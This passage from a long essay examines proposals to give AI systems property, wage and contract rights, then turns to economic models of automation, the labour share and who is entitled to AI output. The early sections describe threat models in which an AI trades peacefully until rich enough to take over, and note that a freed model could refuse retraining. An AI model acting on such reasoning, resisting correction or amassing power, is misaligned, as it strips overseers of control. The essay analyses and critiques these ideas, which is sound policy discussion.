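In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Filan objected to Assadi that Alaskans do useful work, whereas people in this future would not. The AIs could agree to take property only from those who produced nothing, and no productive AI would need to worry about losing its own.

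Assadi replied that the AIs would not all be equally capable. Once people were out of the way, the least capable AIs would be at the bottom. They might still be useful, but newer models would eventually make them obsolete. Like people, they would then be living on their savings, so they would have reason to oppose a rule that let others rob the useless.

This is a good reply if AIs expect to become obsolete and care what happens to their savings afterwards. An AI that could upgrade itself indefinitely would have less to fear. Assadi asked why people could not also be upgraded. Filan thought upgrading AIs would probably be easier, because developers can record how they trained a model and examine its inner workings.

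The AIs could also agree on a rule that protected every AI, including obsolete ones, but no people. Assadi doubts that they would draw the line between AIs and people if the two had long worked together in the same organisations. He argues that denying rights to AIs is what would make that division stand out, and compares the danger to that of slave revolts.

Some of his historical examples support his proposal and others count against it. An ice-cream seller on a beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon, but they share a legal system and Amazon leaves the seller alone. British settlers in Tasmania, who shared no institutions with the people already living there, killed most of them in a brief war and removed the rest. Assadi concludes that robbery is more likely when a much stronger society appears suddenly, and that his proposal works best if AI develops slowly. In January 2026, before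 AI progress accelerated sharply later that year, he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal could apply to a single AI, as long as it gained from trading with people. Assadi's could apply to AIs that had no use for people, as long as there were many of them and they needed property rights to deal with each other. Neither offers much protection from a single AI that doesn't need people or other AIs.

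### Wages and the freedom to leave

Assadi also thinks a right to wages would make companies work harder on alignment. Suppose a company spends £100 million training an AI that can earn £30 million a year. If the AI could keep its wages, the company would recover its costs only if the AI wanted to repay them. Companies would therefore have to learn to train AIs that wanted to repay their training costs.

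But an AI that wants to repay its developer is not necessarily safe. It could repay all its training costs and spend the rest of its income on something dangerous. The two halves of Assadi's case also conflict. AIs have a stake in the legal order only if they keep some property, but a company would make the most money from an AI that willingly gave everything away. If companies succeeded in training such AIs, the right to wages would change very little.

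Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues more broadly for AI autonomy in his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He says that an AI with no legal way to pursue its own goals can only submit, deceive its owner or try to escape. If it could own property, make contracts and choose its work, it could pursue those goals openly. He also makes the moral argument that AIs may have interests that matter in themselves.

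The most serious drawback of this freedom is that developers could no longer correct their mistakes. A company that discovers a dangerous goal in its model can now retrain it. If the model could refuse, the company would have to persuade it or go to court. Freedom would also reduce the return on training AIs, so companies might build fewer of them or look for designs the law didn't cover.

Much therefore depends on which AIs would qualify. Assadi told Filan that property rights made no sense for Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, and that they should go to AIs whose desires persist across different situations. The experiments offering money to current models have not clearly shown such desires. Salib and Goldstein would require less, granting the rights as soon as AIs could reliably use them to their own benefit.

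### Companies that people own and AIs run

To enforce an AI's contract, a court would have to know which AI had made it. In *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel imagine a person in 2030 who asks an AI to speed up their home internet. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the improved network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the plan.

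A court might need to know which person was responsible for an AI, which the paper calls thin identity. Or it might need to know where one AI ends and another begins, so that a penalty affects the one that did wrong. The paper calls this thick identity. The boundary can be unclear, because copies with the same goal may behave like one agent and a single system may contain parts with conflicting goals.

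The paper's solution is an Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Its owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to £50 on data but not to take out a loan. Nothing would count as an act of the A-corp without the certificate, so every valid contract would be traceable to an identifiable human owner.

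Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Suppose an A-corp's manager wants to build a translation business but gives full access to an AI that would rather mine cryptocurrency. That AI spends the money on mining, and the business fails. Managers that foresee this will share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps whose managers fail to foresee it will tend to run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave more like a single agent with consistent goals, and a court could punish it by taking its assets.

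Copying could still make it unclear who controls which companies. If one model ran 1,000 A-corps, a register would show 1,000 separate businesses, but the copies might act together. A regulator worried about concentrated power would have to look at the models as well as the companies. An AI could also put its riskiest work into an A-corp with almost no money, so that victims could recover little by suing. Compulsory insurance and minimum capital requirements, which are the usual remedies for human companies, would help.

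A fine can deter an AI only if losing money sets back something the AI is trying to achieve. If an A-corp can save £1,000 by breaking a rule and has a one in four chance of being caught, a fine of just over £4,000 should be enough to deter a manager that wants the business to have as much money as possible. No fine, however large, will deter a manager that has no use for the money. Fines also fail if the human owner withdraws all the profits every night, because the manager then has no money to lose, like the trading program whose account the fund empties.

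Fines could still work in two other ways. The owner would lose money and could replace the manager. A-corps that kept breaking the law might also go bankrupt, whatever their managers wanted. This is how fines improved accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. But this selection works only after much harm has been done, and it can't prevent an error that can happen only once.

*How to Count AIs* predicts that too few companies would adopt the system voluntarily, and considers making it compulsory. Most AIs that handle money would then have to act through an A-corp. The proposal is more cautious than giving AIs property outright, since people would remain the beneficial owners. It would also give AIs less reason to keep the peace, because an AI would benefit only from whatever its owners left in the business.

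### Paying for a takeover

An AI that can own things can also buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously, and describe how a moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully until it had enough money to become overwhelmingly powerful, and then attack.

They reply that property would make little difference to a weak AI, which people could still control, or to an overwhelmingly powerful one, which could already take what it wanted. In their model, conflict with AIs between these extremes is almost certain without rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it. A delay could still be harmful if the AI used the time to grow stronger, but they think the benefits would usually be greater.

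This reply depends heavily on the claim that conflict is otherwise almost certain. The invented figures below show why. Each row multiplies the chance of a conflict by the chance that people would lose it.

| | Chance of conflict | Chance that people lose it | Overall chance of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights, conflict certain | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| No rights, conflict unlikely | 10% | 50% | 5% |
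| Rights, with a richer AI | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |

If conflict is certain without property rights for AIs, granting those rights is an enormous improvement. If the risk of conflict is only 10 per cent, granting them makes conflict less likely but defeat slightly more likely. Whether ownership makes people safer therefore depends on how dangerous AIs would be without it, which nobody has reliably estimated.

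Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they might have to disclose how they used their computing power. Penalties would have to be severe, because it could be too late by the time a violation caused visible harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight and any general right to privacy. An AI with profitable contracts to lose would have a reason to obey that AIs lack today. But an AI rich enough to threaten people might also be able to hide what it was buying, so the duties would depend on how well inspectors could detect violations.

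### Losing ground peacefully

If machines saved more than people did, they would eventually own most wealth, without anyone breaking the law. Assadi accepts a future in which people do no useful work and live on their investments. Property law would protect what people still had, but would not stop their share of wealth from shrinking.

One reply is that a smaller share of a much larger economy could still make people rich. This is less comforting if they have to bid against machines for land and energy. Another is that governments could tax the machines and would not have to give them a vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies generally cannot vote either, and that few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of trading with them. Moderate taxes on AI systems that own property might be stable for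 the same reason, as long as those systems could not use their wealth to influence the government.

A-corps would slow the transfer of wealth to AI systems, because their profits would belong to people. But owners benefit only if they take money out or sell their shares. If they let the AI managers reinvest all the profits, people could legally own the whole economy while AI systems decided what it was used for.

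### The case from AI welfare

A separate argument for letting AIs own property concerns their own possible welfare. If an AI can suffer, or if its goals matter morally, making it work for nothing and deleting it when convenient could be a grave wrong, even if the AI posed no danger to anyone.

Salib and Goldstein prefer not to base their proposal on AI welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally or whether it must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists have no agreed theory of how consciousness arises. People also have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when they must give something up to do so, as factory farming shows. But Salib and Goldstein suggest that contract and property rights would benefit AIs if AIs turned out to have welfare, because an AI may know better than people do what is good for it and could use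 money to choose it.

Welfare alone is not enough to justify property, though. Animals can suffer, and people protect them with laws against cruelty rather than by letting them own things. An AI might likewise need protection from certain kinds of treatment much more than an income. And if people mistakenly gave resources to a machine that had no welfare, those resources would not be available to the poor.

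The moral case would also make the rights harder to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reassure sceptics that if AIs did something terrible, people could override rights granted only for safety. But the easier the rights are to withdraw, the less reason an AI has to trust them, and the game depends on that trust. People could limit the damage by taking rights only from the AIs responsible, if they could identify them. If AIs have welfare, punishing all of them for what a few had done would be unjust as well as unwise.

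The welfare argument also counts against Assadi's hope that companies will learn to train AIs that gladly hand over their wages. Such training would be an ordinary way to recover an investment if the AI felt nothing, but if the AI had interests of its own, the company would have shaped those interests so that it never asked for anything.

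## How automation divides income between workers and owners

Even if machines never own anything, automation could leave many people with very little. Suppose a translator earns £40,000 a year and a program that does the same work costs £5,000. Customers who don't mind which they use will pay the translator no more than £5,000. The other £35,000 goes to customers through lower prices, or to the program's owners as profit. A translator with enough shares in the program could end up richer, but one with no savings would have to find other work. If machines could do nearly every job this cheaply, people's incomes would depend mostly on what they owned.

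### How easily machines replace workers

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms switch between workers and machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

A common formula for output uses this elasticity:

Y = (K^r + L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

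Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, such as machines and buildings. If competition pays workers and owners what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, the part of national income that goes to human work is:

labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + (K/L)^r)

The rest is the capital share. With one unit of capital per worker, workers and owners each get half of the income. The table shows what happens when capital per worker grows a hundredfold.

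| Elasticity | r | Labour share afterwards | Wage before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 99% | 0.25 → 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9% | 2 → 11 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 1% | 1 → 1 |

(The wages are comparable only within a row.)

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, machines soon outnumber the people who can operate them. If the owners' stock of machines grows a hundredfold, they earn less from it in total than they did before. At an elasticity of 2, extra machines stay useful, so the owners' income grows much faster than wages. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where owners' and workers' shares of income stay the same however much capital people accumulate.

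Wages can rise while the labour share falls. At an elasticity of 2, workers earn more than five times as much as before, although their share has dropped from 50 to 9 per cent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that for any given amount of capital per worker, some labour share makes wages as high as possible. While the share is above that level, further automation raises pay. In the simplest case, with a labour share of s and k units of capital per worker:

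wage = s × k^(1−s)

If k is 10, automation that cuts the labour share from 60 to 43 per cent raises the wage from 1.51 to 1.60. Cutting the share further, to 20 per cent, lowers the wage to 1.26.

### The forecast of extreme inequality

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will push the elasticity above 1, and that nearly all income will then go to the owners of capital. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate among fewer and fewer people unless a shock such as a war interrupts this.

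Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have needed each other. They compare owners of capital to people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner can get richer by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, which supports this view at least for the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

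Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines can make every product, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but extra machines would no longer become less useful for lack of workers. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 per cent.

How unequal incomes became would depend on who owned the capital. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

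| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | Well over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, as a rough guess | 0.95 |

If every kind of wealth gained equally from automation, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in a place like Kansas City does not help make robots. The poorer half own about 1 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent.

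Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing after that, because rich people save more of their income and have access to investments closed to everyone else. Private companies, for example, held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to give underused workers modern equipment.

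The weakest part of the forecast is its assumption that today's owners will still be the owners after such an upheaval. Trammell and Patel think new AI companies are likely to displace the old ones. If that happened, many large fortunes could disappear, but ownership would not become any more equal.

### Whether capital would keep growing

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but he argues that a rise to 70 or 80 per cent is very different from a rise to 100 per cent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he describes two ways the share could reach 100 per cent. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, or capital could grow without limit while workers still earned something.

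He says that perfect substitution would make labour worthless, which isn't quite right. In the formula above, the wage stays at 1, and the labour share shrinks only because the number of machines grows. So unless machines also become very cheap, both routes depend on capital continuing to grow.

It will keep growing only if new machines always earn enough to attract savings. Owners have to cover the value their machines lose each year, plus whatever return persuades people to save instead of spend. Albrecht suggests 30 per cent for the loss of value, because AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete, and 3 per cent for the savers:

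required return = 30% + 3% = 33%

Suppose the elasticity is 2 and that £100 of extra machinery always adds at least £25 a year to output, however much machinery there is. The return on new machines is then:

25% × (1 + √(L/K))

The return on new machines falls to the required 33 per cent when there are about 10 units of capital per worker. Investment beyond replacement stops there, and workers still receive 24 per cent of income. If machines lost only 5 per cent of their value each year, the required return would be 8 per cent. New machines would always earn more than that, so investment would continue and the labour share would fall towards zero.

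Albrecht's 33 per cent probably overstates the obstacle. A chip loses value when a better one costs the same, but the owner's next £100 then buys more computing than the last £100 did. Albrecht recognises that progress makes machines more useful as well as obsolete, and says the outcome depends on which effect is stronger, but his example puts a number only on obsolescence.

He points out that a shortage of land or energy could also stop capital from growing. But this would not necessarily help workers, because the income could go to whoever owned the land, as it does in Korinek's model of people and machines.

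Albrecht also objects to the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. Who bears a tax depends on who can avoid it, and savers can avoid this one by saving less. In the example, savers must still earn 3 per cent after tax, so a 20 per cent tax on their return means that machines must earn 3.75 per cent after depreciation. Firms then have 8.2 units of capital per worker instead of 9.8. Each worker's wage falls by 0.067 and the tax raises 0.061 per worker, so workers would be slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue.

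This objection is strong while most people still live on wages, provided savers would spend their money rather than accept a lower return. It matters much less once there are hardly any wages to lose, which is the situation Trammell and Patel have in mind.

In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share* (2021), the economists Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee proved that the labour share goes to zero under certain conditions. The proof assumes that robots can make more robots, that some households are patient enough to keep the economy saving, and that people do not keep shifting their spending towards human work as they get richer.

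### Paying for the human touch

That last assumption could easily be wrong. A concert by human musicians has to employ human musicians, even if robots can play just as well. Trammell takes up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using a person whose satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) and human work (L) is:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give this person ten times as much satisfaction as human work can. But each further unit of them adds less, and the number of workers does not grow. With one unit of human work per person, the labour share is as follows:

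| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

So even a mild taste for human work could eventually bring nearly all spending back to workers. In this example, human work is also a luxury, meaning people spend a larger share of their money on it as they get richer. Trammell says economists often miss the effect because they usually lump all goods together as "output".

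He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because other things besides human work will stay scarce, and the rich could spend their money on those instead, such as beaches and historical artefacts. Some machine services could also stay valuable in any quantity, because buyers want more of them than their rivals have. For example, if one side in a lawsuit or a war doubles its spending, the other has a reason to do the same.

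Time also limits demand for services performed by humans. People who hire a driver today are mainly paying to get somewhere. If a robot car drove better, they would hire a human driver only if they wanted the driver's company. A human concert takes up an evening, and Trammell suggests that if machine-made entertainment became good enough, many people would not go to the concert even if it were free.

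Trammell's main argument is that inventors will keep finding new uses for machines. People went on to invent cars and smartphones, for example, but an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend everything else on singers. Trammell also cites Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because competitors introduced so many alternatives.

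The comparison with Coca-Cola is less convincing than the one with Mongolia. Coca-Cola is a single product, whereas people can invent new kinds of human work, just as they have invented new sports. But spending on live human performance would have to grow enormously to replace the wages people earn now. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of US GDP, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

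Trammell also cites some evidence from the recent past. A 2023 study by Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. The labour share still fell as the country became richer, because new technology made capital more useful. This supports Trammell's conclusion that a taste for human work would slow the fall but not reverse it. He describes his case as a collection of arguments of varying rigour, and accepts that people may go on preferring human footballers and chess players to any machine.

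Even a high labour share might not help most workers. If people spent their money on a few famous singers, the labour share could stay high while almost everybody's pay became a tiny part of the economy.

### The pace of automation

The forecasts so far concern an economy in which machines can do almost everything. Before then, the jobs that still need people can limit what the whole economy produces. A 2026 growth model by Jones and Tonetti treats production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, much as a restaurant can't replace its cook with more waiters. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but surprisingly slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do.

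These bottlenecks can also keep the labour share up, as long as automation does not outrun the growth of capital. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines do a fraction a of them, then:

labour income ÷ capital income = ((1 − a) ÷ a)² × K/L

If machines do half of all tasks and there are 2 units of capital per worker, workers receive two-thirds of income. If automation then spreads to 90 per cent of tasks while capital grows by 20 per cent a year, as it did in the example based on von Neumann's model, workers' share depends on how long the change takes.

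| Years to automate 90% of tasks | Capital per worker by then | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21 | 21% |
| 24 | 159 | 66% |
| 40 | 2,940 | 97% |

Slow automation leaves time to build so many machines that the remaining human tasks become the scarce part of production, which supports wages. If automation is fast, workers crowd into those tasks before there are enough machines to make their work valuable. Even so, the wage in the 13-year case is more than twice what it was at the start. Scarcity stops protecting wages once machines can do those tasks too.

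Nobody knows how long automation will take. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that it follows a preset S-shaped curve, and acknowledges that this schedule is the model's largest real-world uncertainty. In the basic version of the simulation, a foreign owner of AI buys a country's entire capital stock because the country has no foreign trade, so the owner can spend its profits only on local assets. Adding trade produces a range of results instead of this single one.

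### Why the next generation could be poorer

So far, automation has made the economy as a whole richer, even if workers got a smaller share. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes how it could eventually make everybody poorer. In their model, people work when young, live on their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. Production needs code and physical capital, such as buildings.

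Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, explains what happens when code becomes more durable:

1. Programmers can sell longer-lasting code, so their wages rise. Young people who would otherwise have become priests, the model's other occupation, start programming.
2. The young save more out of their higher wages, which pays for more capital, and output grows.
3. Old code accumulates. New programmers have to compete with code whose authors may be dead, and their wages fall.
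4. The young now save less, while the old spend what they saved. The next generation has less capital to work with.

Suppose that young people earn £100 and save £40, which becomes the next generation's capital. If automation later cuts their wages to £60 and they save the same proportion, they leave £24. In a simple economy where output is proportional to capital, better code would have to make each pound of capital two-thirds more productive to keep output from falling.

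The problem is too little saving rather than too few buyers, as in one of the models Imas worked through. Kotlikoff, however, presents it partly as a lack of demand.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in *Robots* that robots are more likely to harm later generations when people save little, when buyers readily switch to automated goods, and when production depends heavily on traditional capital. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots make later generations poorer but large ones make them richer. Transfers from the old to the young can ensure that every generation gains.

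The conclusion of *Robots Are Us* depends heavily on its assumption that nobody leaves an inheritance. Kotlikoff says there is hardly any evidence of widespread concern for the next generation in rich countries, and points to the debts and environmental damage that older people are leaving behind. But some rich families, or a government, could keep enough capital in place by themselves. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to do this, so the danger in their forecast is that a few people save so much that they end up owning nearly everything, whereas the danger in *Robots Are Us* is that hardly anyone saves enough.

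Kotlikoff contrasts his model with an influential 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In theirs, only people can invent new tasks, so there is always more for workers to do, and families share the gains with their descendants. Kotlikoff replies that AI can already help develop products such as drugs, and that very few people could make a living inventing tasks. His first point is much stronger now than when he and his colleagues wrote *Robots Are Us*.

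### What has happened to the labour share

The labour share in the United States is at its lowest since records began in 1947. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, put it at 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. The figures cover businesses outside farming, and statisticians have revised them several times since.

| Quarter of 2026 | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
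| First | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Third | 53.0% | Due on 8 December |

The latest figure for workers' share of output, 53.0 per cent, comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. The Bureau calls this the lowest in the series, so its annual revision in the autumn must have raised the second-quarter figure. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. Workers' share of output therefore fell even though their pay rose.

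Much of the decline in US workers' share of GDP happened before the current AI boom. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to manufacturing jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and tighter cost control. Daco still thinks the share could fall below 50 per cent.

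Part of the recent fall may come from how the Bureau measures the share. It counts taxes such as customs duties as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Suppose a business produces £100 of output and pays £5 in these taxes, and its workers get 60 per cent of the rest, or £57. If the taxes rise to £8, the workers get about £55, so the official labour share falls from 57 to about 55 per cent, even though they still get 60 per cent of the rest.

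Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, excluded these taxes from his calculations in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On his measure, the labour share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022. It did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, but his figures end before the latest official lows.

Higher markups, meaning the gap between what firms charge and what production costs them, could also explain part of the longer decline. In that case, owners would be gaining from weak competition, and the fall would say little about how easily machines replace workers. (The economist Matthew Rognlie has attributed much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and markups, but the Bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied homes.)

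None of these economists attributes a measurable part of the fall to AI. Prakken argues that wide use of AI agents would lower the labour share, because they can almost perfectly replace workers in some occupations and the cost of running them is falling quickly. He therefore regards a falling share as the surest sign that firms have adopted AI agents. Many predict that investment in AI will push the share down further, but Prakken says only that it may and that it hasn't yet.

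## Arguments about who is entitled to the output

Economic models can estimate how much income the owners of machines would receive, but not whether they would be entitled to it. People who argue about that appeal to investment, shared knowledge, need and power. (Whether the machines themselves have a claim is a separate question.)

An invented case helps to separate these arguments. A company starts in 2030 and builds machines that can design better machines. By 2130 its founders are dead, and machines have designed every machine it uses. The founders' great-grandchildren own 60 per cent of the shares. A pension fund bought the other 40 per cent a year ago at the market price.

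### Investment, risk and lawful title

The owners' argument runs as follows:

1. The founders paid for the first machines with their own money and could have lost it all.
2. Someone who lawfully makes or buys a productive thing is entitled to what it produces.
3. An owner may sell that thing or leave it to somebody else, who then has the same rights.

If all this is true, the present shareholders are entitled to everything the company earns.

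In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders proposed putting half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. The law professor Ilya Somin replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026). He argues that stock is private property, so the US Constitution requires the government to pay for any it takes, even if Congress calls the seizure a tax. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court objected when New York City made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. His argument may well predict what US courts would do, but a constitution can protect property even when the owners do not deserve it.

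Francois objects that the usual reason for protecting owners would disappear once machines do all the inventing without human help. Societies let inventors keep their profits partly to encourage others to invent, but a tax on the last human owners would not discourage any inventors. He concludes that a society could share out the income, or even nationalise the machines, without reducing future growth.

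That argument is convincing about invention, but growth also depends on saving. If a government spent money that the owners would have reinvested, the economy would grow more slowly. The government could avoid this by reinvesting as much as the owners would have.

It is harder to deal with investors who see the tax coming. Suppose a project costs £100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of producing self-improving machines worth £1 billion. The investors' expected gain is:

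0.2 × £1 billion × (1 − tax rate) − £100 million

Without a tax, the investors expect to gain £100 million. With a 50 per cent tax on the proceeds, they expect to gain nothing, and at any higher rate they would not invest, so the machines would not be built. A government that took half the proceeds could preserve the incentive to invest by also paying half the cost.

The tax's start date matters too. If investors discount future profits by 7 per cent a year and the company earns the same profit every year, profits after year 50 make up only 3 per cent of the company's value to them today. A tax that began then would hardly affect their decision to invest. But if profits grow by 5 per cent a year, those later profits make up 39 per cent of the value. Machines that improve themselves could produce this kind of growth, so Francois's tax could discourage the investment needed to build them.

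Nobody knows how much taxing AI companies would discourage investment. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. They call any forecast of its effect on investment speculative, but think AI is probably lucrative enough to withstand it. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that taking shares in AI companies would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. A government could also promise low taxes, then raise them once AI systems could invent on their own. Investors in later technologies would then have less reason to trust the government, though by that point new technologies might not need investors.

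The great-grandchildren who inherited the company risked nothing and built nothing, so their claim depends entirely on the founders' right to leave them the shares. The pension fund risked its money, but that money went to a previous shareholder and bought no new machines. Still, its pensioners gained nothing from the founders' success, because the share price already reflected it. Taking their shares without warning would be harsher than taxing the heirs. If everybody had expected a tax, though, the fund would have paid less for the shares.

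### Shared knowledge and public research

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this knowledge to oil, a public resource whose profits Norway and Alaska share with their citizens. He concludes that if a company grows rich by using what belongs to everyone, everyone should get part of the proceeds.

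Somin replies that this reasoning would justify confiscating almost anything. Houses, phones and refrigerators depend on earlier discoveries, and his own writing on democracy draws on ancient Greece. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that the governments of Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled their oil and minerals.

Learning from earlier work is different from copying it, though. A refrigerator manufacturer, unlike an AI developer, does not need to copy millions of complete books. The copying is a good reason to pay the authors, but Somin points out that they can sue, and that giving shares to the government would not compensate them.

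Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over about 500,000 pirated books, or roughly $3,000 a book. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that there are more than a billion websites, and suggest that similar claims across the industry could exceed a trillion dollars. They regard companies' use of this material as a wrong against society as a whole, and public ownership as a suitable remedy. But the settlement concerned pirated copies, so it is a poor guide to what companies owe for training on pages that anyone can read. Courts can also give shares directly to the people wronged. The settlement of a privacy case against Clearview, a facial-recognition company, gave the claimants a 23 per cent stake.

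Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, distinguishes artists whose influence on a model is easy to identify from everybody else. When AI image generators became popular, users noticed that the generators often imitated the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. A licensing scheme could pay artists like him without changing who owns the AI. But one ordinary person's data is practically worthless except as part of a huge collection.

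RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues that such low prices reflect weak bargaining power, and that people who supply data should be able to negotiate together. It describes a 2021 memo, circulated among Anthropic's leaders, that proposed giving data producers shares in the models they had helped train. RadicalxChange supports this proposal and separately argues that society as a whole should have a stake.

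Even if the public's contribution was essential, it is unclear how large a share the public should have. Suppose a model is worth £100, and would be worth nothing without either the developers' work or the public's data. Each group could claim to have made the whole £100 possible, but they cannot both receive all of it. An equal split would give the public half, or a third if chipmakers were also essential. Removing any one person's data, however, would barely change the model's value.

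The claim based on publicly funded research has similar limits. Until the mid-2010s, most notable AI models came from universities. By 2023, however, the US government was spending $3.33 billion a year on AI research, while private investors worldwide were putting about $96 billion into AI (figures cited in Carvalho 2025, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*). A share based on current spending would therefore be small. One could argue for a larger share because the early research came before investors could expect a profit. But governments funded that research without asking for a share, and they already tax the profits.

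Shared knowledge is therefore a reason to pay people whose work companies wrongly copied and to give the public some return. An ordinary tax could provide that return without public ownership. So could the public trust that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes, which would license training data for a percentage of the revenue. Sanders also wants the public to have votes on company boards, which requires a different argument.

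By 2130, the founders of the inherited company and everyone whose work trained its first machines are dead. If a century weakens the claim of the founders' great-grandchildren, it also weakens the claim of an author's great-grandchildren. It weakens the case for a general public share less, because everyone alive in 2130 could claim to have inherited human knowledge equally, without tracing their ancestors.

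### Need and equality

People who cannot earn a living still need food, regardless of who invented the machines that do the work. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society owes something to workers who lose their jobs to automation, because they are "collateral damage" of progress that benefits everyone else. These workers cannot fully insure against unemployment, and they may lose status, friends and a sense of purpose along with their pay.

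This is a claim to compensation, so it applies only to people who have lost something. In 2130 there may be nobody alive who has ever had a job. The claim from need would still apply, because it requires only that people lack enough to live on and that others could provide it at a reasonable cost.

That cost might be low. If machines produced £500,000 a year for each person and a decent life cost £25,000, meeting everyone's needs would take 5 per cent of output. Being hungry does not make someone a part-owner of a factory, but people can be entitled to support without owning its source, as children are entitled to schooling without owning the school.

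Equality would require much more than 5 per cent. Carvalho argues that nobody choosing a society without knowing their place in it would pick one where a few prosper and everyone else lives in insecurity and deprivation. This is a persuasive argument against destitution, but people choosing this way might accept great inequality if even the poorest lived comfortably.

Francois also argues that under capitalism, higher incomes encourage people to work and invent, which benefits others. If machines do both, that justification for inequality disappears, and he sees no reason why everyone could not consume the same amount. He would support even people who are "willingly slothful", and an economy without jobs would offer them little work to refuse anyway.

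The argument is especially strong against the great-grandchildren, who did nothing to earn their incomes. They could reply that their wealth harms nobody if everyone else has enough. But rich owners can bid up the price of land, just as machines can, and £25,000 a year might then no longer cover the rent. Meeting people's needs can therefore require limits on inequality, or payments that rise with rents.

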